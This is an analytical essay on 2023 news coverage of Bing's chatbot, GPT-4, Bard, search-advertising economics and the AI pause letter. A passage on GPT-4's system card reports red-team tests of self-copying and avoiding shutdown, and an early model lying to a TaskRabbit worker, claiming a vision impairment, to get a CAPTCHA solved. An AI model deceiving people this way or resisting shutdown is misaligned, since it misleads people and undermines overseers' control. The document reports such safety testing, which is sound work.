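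On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five chat turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new chat, which cleared the text. Microsoft said that most users stopped before five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. Those figures do not measure how many chats had gone wrong. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported another restriction, that Bing would no longer discuss itself.

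Shorter chats could stop a quarrel from escalating, but they could not prevent errors like those in the Gap summary, which came in a single answer. The problem may not have been new to Microsoft. Popular Science pointed to complaints, still online, from people in India who had received similarly troubling replies from a test version of the chatbot in November 2022.

Reuters did little of its own reporting on these conversations. *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (Joseph, 2023) attributed the reports of potentially dangerous answers to "some media outlets" without naming them, although the Reuters handbook told reporters to name a rival whose story they repeated. Joseph added that conversations with both Bing and Bard had been unpredictable. Google did not open Bard to the public until March, so most of the evidence about Bard still came from Google's own publicity.

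The story's only first-hand example came from a Reuters reporter who asked Bing for the price of car air filters. The answer included advertisements for filters from the website Parts Geek. This was weak evidence of unpredictability, because Microsoft had put them there on purpose.

### Advertising and the cost of an answer

The air-filter test came from a better-sourced Reuters story published the same day, *Exclusive-Microsoft's Bing plans AI ads in early pitch to advertisers* (2023). An advertising executive who asked not to be named said Microsoft had demonstrated Bing to a large agency that week and planned to put paid links in the chatbot's answers. Michael Cohen of the agency Horizon Media, who had seen a separate demonstration, said Microsoft seemed "intent on starting off immediately with paid ads integrated". The reporters had seen such ads themselves.

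Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, Yusuf Mehdi, had already said at the launch that the new Bing would carry advertisements from the start (Goldman, 2023, *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*). According to the exclusive, Microsoft was placing existing search advertisements inside the chatbot's replies and planned a second format for particular industries, so that a question about the best hotels in Mexico might bring up hotel advertisements. Microsoft had not said when companies could buy space in the chatbot directly.

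Reuters had also seen a note from Omnicom, a large advertising group, warning clients that search advertising could bring in less money in the short term if chatbots took up the top of the page and carried no advertisements. The danger was greater for Google, which had far more search revenue than Microsoft.

Chatbot answers also cost more to produce than search results. On 22 February Reuters published a story on the expense, still available in the Inquirer as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem*. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, though he expected the cost to fall quickly. Altman had put the cost of a ChatGPT conversation at a couple of cents or more.

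Morgan Stanley's estimate was lower. Each tenth of Google's searches that moved to a language model would add about $1.2 billion to its costs, according to a summary on the financial site TipRanks, so moving half of them would add $6 billion, or about a tenth of Alphabet's 2022 profit of nearly $60 billion.

The $6 billion estimate assumes that each answer costs very little. If people made 10 billion searches a day, as Microsoft said, and Google handled 90% of them, half of Google's searches would come to about 1.6 trillion a year, and $6 billion would be less than 0.4 cents for each. At two cents each, the total would be about $33 billion, more than half of Alphabet's profit. A ChatGPT conversation usually contained several answers, which explains some of the difference, but small differences in the cost of an answer would still determine whether the new kind of search hurt Google's profits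 badly or only slightly.

### Whether Bing gained on Google

Six weeks after the launch, Sriram and Mehta reported in *OpenAI tech gives Microsoft's Bing a boost in search battle with Google* that page visits to Bing had risen by 15.8% since 7 February, while Google's had fallen by nearly 1%, according to Similarweb estimates. Some analysts told Reuters that Google could still keep its lead.

Bing's growth of 15.8% and Google's fall of nearly 1% make the contest look closer than it was. Similarweb put Google's share of the world search market at 90.88% and Bing's at 2.98%, according to gHacks' *Microsoft Bing*. Bing's growth was therefore worth about half a percentage point of the market, or just under $1 billion by Microsoft's estimate of $2 billion per point. Google's fall would come to almost twice as many visits as Bing gained, so Bing cannot account for all of it. In February Reuters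 had put Bing's share at about a tenth of the market, without explaining how it was measured.

Much of the increase also came at once. Similarweb's *Bing Gets a 15% Daily Traffic Bump from ChatGPT Integration* reported that Bing already had 31.7 million visits on 8 February, 15% above its daily average for the previous six months. Most people were still on the waiting list that day, so many of the visitors must have come to look at the new Bing or to sign up. The two figures may use different baselines, but they suggest that traffic jumped quickly and then stayed about level.

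Bing has gained some ground since then. From January to September 2026, it averaged 4.85% of searches worldwide and Google averaged 90.42%, according to StatCounter, a web-traffic firm cited in MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026). Google's share is about three points below the 93.7% StatCounter reported for February 2023, but its yearly average was even lower in 2014, long before ChatGPT. Bing's share is higher in the United States, at 10.52% according to Search Engine Journal, and on desktop computers, at just over 10% worldwide.

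If Bing started from about 3%, it has gained roughly two points in three and a half years, worth about $4 billion a year by Microsoft's estimate of about $2 billion a point. That is a lot of money, but the change is far from the upheaval many people expected in February 2023. These shares cover only search engines, so they exclude the questions people now ask ChatGPT instead.

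## GPT-4 and the reporting of risk in March 2023

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 on Tuesday 14 March 2023, people had already been using it in Bing for five weeks. Dastin (2023) first covered the release for Reuters at 1.36 pm New York time, and the agency updated the story that evening. A full version, from Reuters (2023), called GPT-4 "multimodal", meaning that it could accept images as well as text. Subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus could use it with text, and developers could join a waiting list. OpenAI held image input back as a research preview. The story did not make clear that GPT-4 could only reply in text.

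OpenAI said GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers in a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. It also said that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content, and scored 40% higher on certain tests of factuality. Altman called GPT-4 "still flawed".

All these results came from OpenAI, and Reuters said so. Both percentages are relative. A model that is 82% less likely to answer a forbidden request still answers 18 for every 100 that the old one answered, and Reuters did not give the old model's rate. The story's only outside source, Rishi Jaluria of the bank RBC Capital Markets, talked about what Microsoft stood to earn from its cloud service.

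Some readers saw only the good results. The Hindu's *Microsoft-backed OpenAI starts release of powerful AI known as GPT-4* (2023) reports the bar exam result but doesn't mention errors, disallowed content or Altman's remark. Its page was last changed more than two hours after the Reuters update, so the newspaper had either kept an earlier version of the story or cut those details.

### What the release story left out

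OpenAI published a long technical report with the announcement, and the report included a "system card" on the model's dangers. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful behaviour out of GPT-4 in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, but Reuters did not mention this testing.

In one test for loss of control, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined whether early versions of GPT-4 could, without human help, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It found them ineffective at this. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The centre did not test the version that OpenAI released, so the result was preliminary.

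In the technical report, OpenAI also withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Reuters did not mention this secrecy either, though it soon became part of the argument over whether to pause AI development.

### The model behind Bing

Microsoft confirmed on the day of the release that the new Bing ran on GPT-4. In its story, Reuters said only that Microsoft was integrating OpenAI's latest technology into its products, but other outlets linked the new Bing to GPT-4, for example in *OpenAI Announces Official Launch of GPT-4 Multimodal Tech* (Parisi, 2023).

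The confirmation meant that Bing's erratic replies in February had come from a version of the model that OpenAI now presented as its most capable and best aligned with human intentions. The public had been using that version for weeks before OpenAI published its safety tests. The 82% figure measures how often the model goes along with a forbidden request, so it is of little use for judging failures like Bing's quarrel over *Avatar*, which began when a user asked for cinema times. Still, Microsoft had customised an early version of GPT-4 and written its own instructions for it, so Bing's behaviour is weak evidence about the model that OpenAI released in March.

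Google opened Bard to the public a week later, on 21 March, with a waiting list for users in the United States and Britain. Reuters' *Google begins opening access to its ChatGPT competitor Bard* (2023) describes a demonstration that Jack Krawczyk, a Google product director, gave the agency. Bard offered three drafts of each answer and a button for searching the web instead. Google said that Bard was not proficient at writing computer code, carried no advertising for now, and could draw on only a limited amount of a conversation. Microsoft had limited Bing's chats a month earlier by a different method. Google itself pointed out some of Bard's mistakes, including a wrong claim about how much light ferns need. Bard also wrote nine paragraphs when asked for four. Google was more candid than in its February video, but it was still running the demonstration. The version published under the same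 title by KSL, a Utah news site, lacks the lines about code, memory and advertising.

### Risk in the February stories

In its December story on OpenAI's revenue, Reuters had mentioned risk mainly as Google's reason for holding back its own chatbot. In February, politicians and their aides brought up other dangers.

The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, sent Reuters written comments for a story published on 3 February. *Exclusive-ChatGPT in spotlight as EU's Breton bats for tougher AI rules* (Foo and Mukherjee, 2023) reported that "some experts" feared plagiarism, fraud and misinformation. Breton mentioned bias and false information, and said people needed to know when they were dealing with a chatbot. The story also raised the use of copyrighted material in training.

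The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. The draft treated ChatGPT as a general-purpose system that other companies could use for high-risk purposes, such as selecting job candidates or scoring people's credit. Breton wanted OpenAI to work closely with those companies to help them comply. Businesses worried about the cost, and 51% of respondents to a survey by the industry body appliedAI expected the Act to slow their AI development. Reuters wrote that Breton had proposed the rules "last year", but the European Commission had published them in April 2021. The EU reached a deal on the Act in December 2023 (Deutsch, 2023, *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT*).

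Copies of the Breton story also differ in how they attribute the UBS estimate. In one, Foo and Mukherjee credit UBS and Similarweb with the claim that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Another says only that ChatGPT "has been rated" the fastest-growing. By 13 February, Reuters' *As ChatGPT's popularity explodes, U.S. lawmakers take an interest* (2023) gave the 100 million figure as an estimate without naming its source, and presented the growth record as a consequence of that figure.

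That story, by Diane Bartz, reported that Altman had met several members of Congress in January. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden said the senator had pressed Altman about bias that could lead to discrimination in housing or jobs. Another congressional aide said most of constituents' concern came from educators worried about cheating. Andrew Burt, an AI liability lawyer, expected hostile states and other groups to use chatbots to produce false or harmful information in large quantities.

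Most of these dangers came from people misusing a chatbot or from errors and bias in its output. Representative Ted Lieu came closest to expressing a broader fear when he wrote that he was "freaked out" by AI "left unchecked and unregulated". But he was asking for regulation, and Reuters did not report him as saying that AI might escape human control.

Bartz also asked ChatGPT how governments should regulate it. Reuters wrote that the chatbot "demurred" and quoted its answer last, after the human sources. The topics it listed, including privacy, bias and transparency, show what often appeared in text about AI regulation, but the answer has no value as testimony from the system being regulated.

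### The pause letter

In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Narayan, Hu and colleagues reported on 29 March, in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, that more than 1,000 people had signed, including Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and staff at Google's DeepMind, but that Altman had not. The signatories wanted the pause to last until the industry had common safety rules that outside experts could audit.

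The Reuters story said the letter described risks "in the form of economic and political disruptions". Those words come from a passage near the end of the letter, about the institutions society would need to cope with AI. An earlier passage contained four questions, ending with "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", which Reuters did not quote on 29 March.

Other outlets mentioned control near the top of their stories. The Verge, in a passage reproduced on the blog Joe.My.God., quoted the letter's warning about systems that "no one", including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". CNN's headline, on a story by Kelly, reported a call for a pause in an "out of control" AI race. The letter warned both of systems that their makers can't reliably control and of an out-of-control race between companies. These are different problems, because a race can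 be out of control even when each system does exactly what its maker wants.

None of the Reuters stories discussed here explicitly mentions loss of control over AI. The idea appears only indirectly, in a 31 March report that critics had accused the institute of putting "imagined apocalyptic scenarios" ahead of present harms such as racist or sexist bias. Reuters published many more stories in these months, and one of them may well have covered loss of control earlier.

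In its 29 March story, Reuters gave readers some reason to question the motives behind the letter. It named the Musk Foundation as one of the institute's main funders and noted that Musk's carmaker, Tesla, used AI, but did not mention that Musk had co-founded OpenAI, the company with most to lose from a pause. Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, told Reuters that such statements were "meant to raise hype", and wanted researchers to be more transparent instead of pausing. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, also complained that the big companies were "increasingly secretive". OpenAI's technical report had just given both of them good reason to complain about secrecy.

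Martin Coulter's Reuters article, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, reported objections that were more damaging because they came from people whose work the letter cited. Reuters counted four such critics. Three of them, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of large language models. The fourth was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut. The objections therefore concerned two of the 12 works the letter cited. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was also cited, supported the letter and thought it sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

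Mitchell argued that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and drew attention away from people AI was already harming. She also said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so a rival laboratory could not easily tell whether its next system would break the pause.

Dori-Hacohen argued in her research that AI already in use could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that it "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". On that view, a pause limited to systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not address much of the danger. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said that citing researchers in the letter meant only that they supported the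 sentence citing them, and that Musk had played no part in drafting it.

Reuters later corrected the story to describe the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute rather than the primary one. In surviving copies of the 29 March story, Reuters still describes the institute as "primarily funded" by the foundation and two other donors, citing the EU's transparency register.

No pause followed the letter. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was continuing rapidly, but that the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about the technology.

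### Studies of the wider coverage

None of the studies of news coverage of ChatGPT discussed here gives separate figures for Reuters. The closest in time, *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023), collected 10,902 headlines about AI from 23 November 2022 to 29 March 2023. The monthly total rose from 748 in December to 2,716 in February. Karanouh removed duplicates and irrelevant items, and software classed 43% of the remaining 7,989 headlines as positive, 38% as neutral and 19% as negative.

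The software judged tone mainly from the words in a headline and made some obvious mistakes, such as labelling "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" as positive. When Karanouh classified the headlines about jobs by hand, she found nearly twice as many negative ones as the software had. Her sample ends on the day Reuters reported the pause letter. She also cites Hu's Reuters story for the claim that ChatGPT had reached "100,000 million users", a thousand times the UBS estimate.

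*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found mostly neutral to positive coverage, in 24,827 articles from 703 outlets published between January 2018 and November 2023. Stories about business were more positive than those about regulation and security. But about 12% of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, and these probably made the coverage look more favourable than independent reporting was. The paper also describes an earlier study, by Garvey and Maskal, that did include Reuters and found mostly positive coverage of AI, but its sample ended in 2018.

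Björklund, the critic in Reuters' story about the pause letter, later co-wrote *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). It compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites. Software identified the type of situation, such as a warning, in each of about 49,000 sentences mentioning AI, and the role each participant played. Media attention rose tenfold after the release, and the articles associated AI more closely with danger. This is compatible with a mostly positive tone, since an article can welcome a product and still mention its risks.

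Reuters was not among the 18 sites, but some of its reports may have entered the sample through MSN, which republishes other outlets' news. The researchers removed near-identical articles, so a Reuters report that several sites reprinted would probably count only once.

Fears about control were more prominent in the May coverage that Yadlin and Marciano (2024) examined in *Hallucinating a political future*. They read 294 items from the three days in ChatGPT's first year with the most coverage: 7 February, just after Google announced Bard, and 2 and 16 May. Their quotations about "existential risk" and AI "manipulating humans into ceding control" come from the May articles, though they also cite a few February items about machines matching or surpassing human abilities. The choice of days explains much of the difference, because the main news on 2 May was that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton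 had left Google to warn about the technology, and on 16 May Altman testified before the US Senate.
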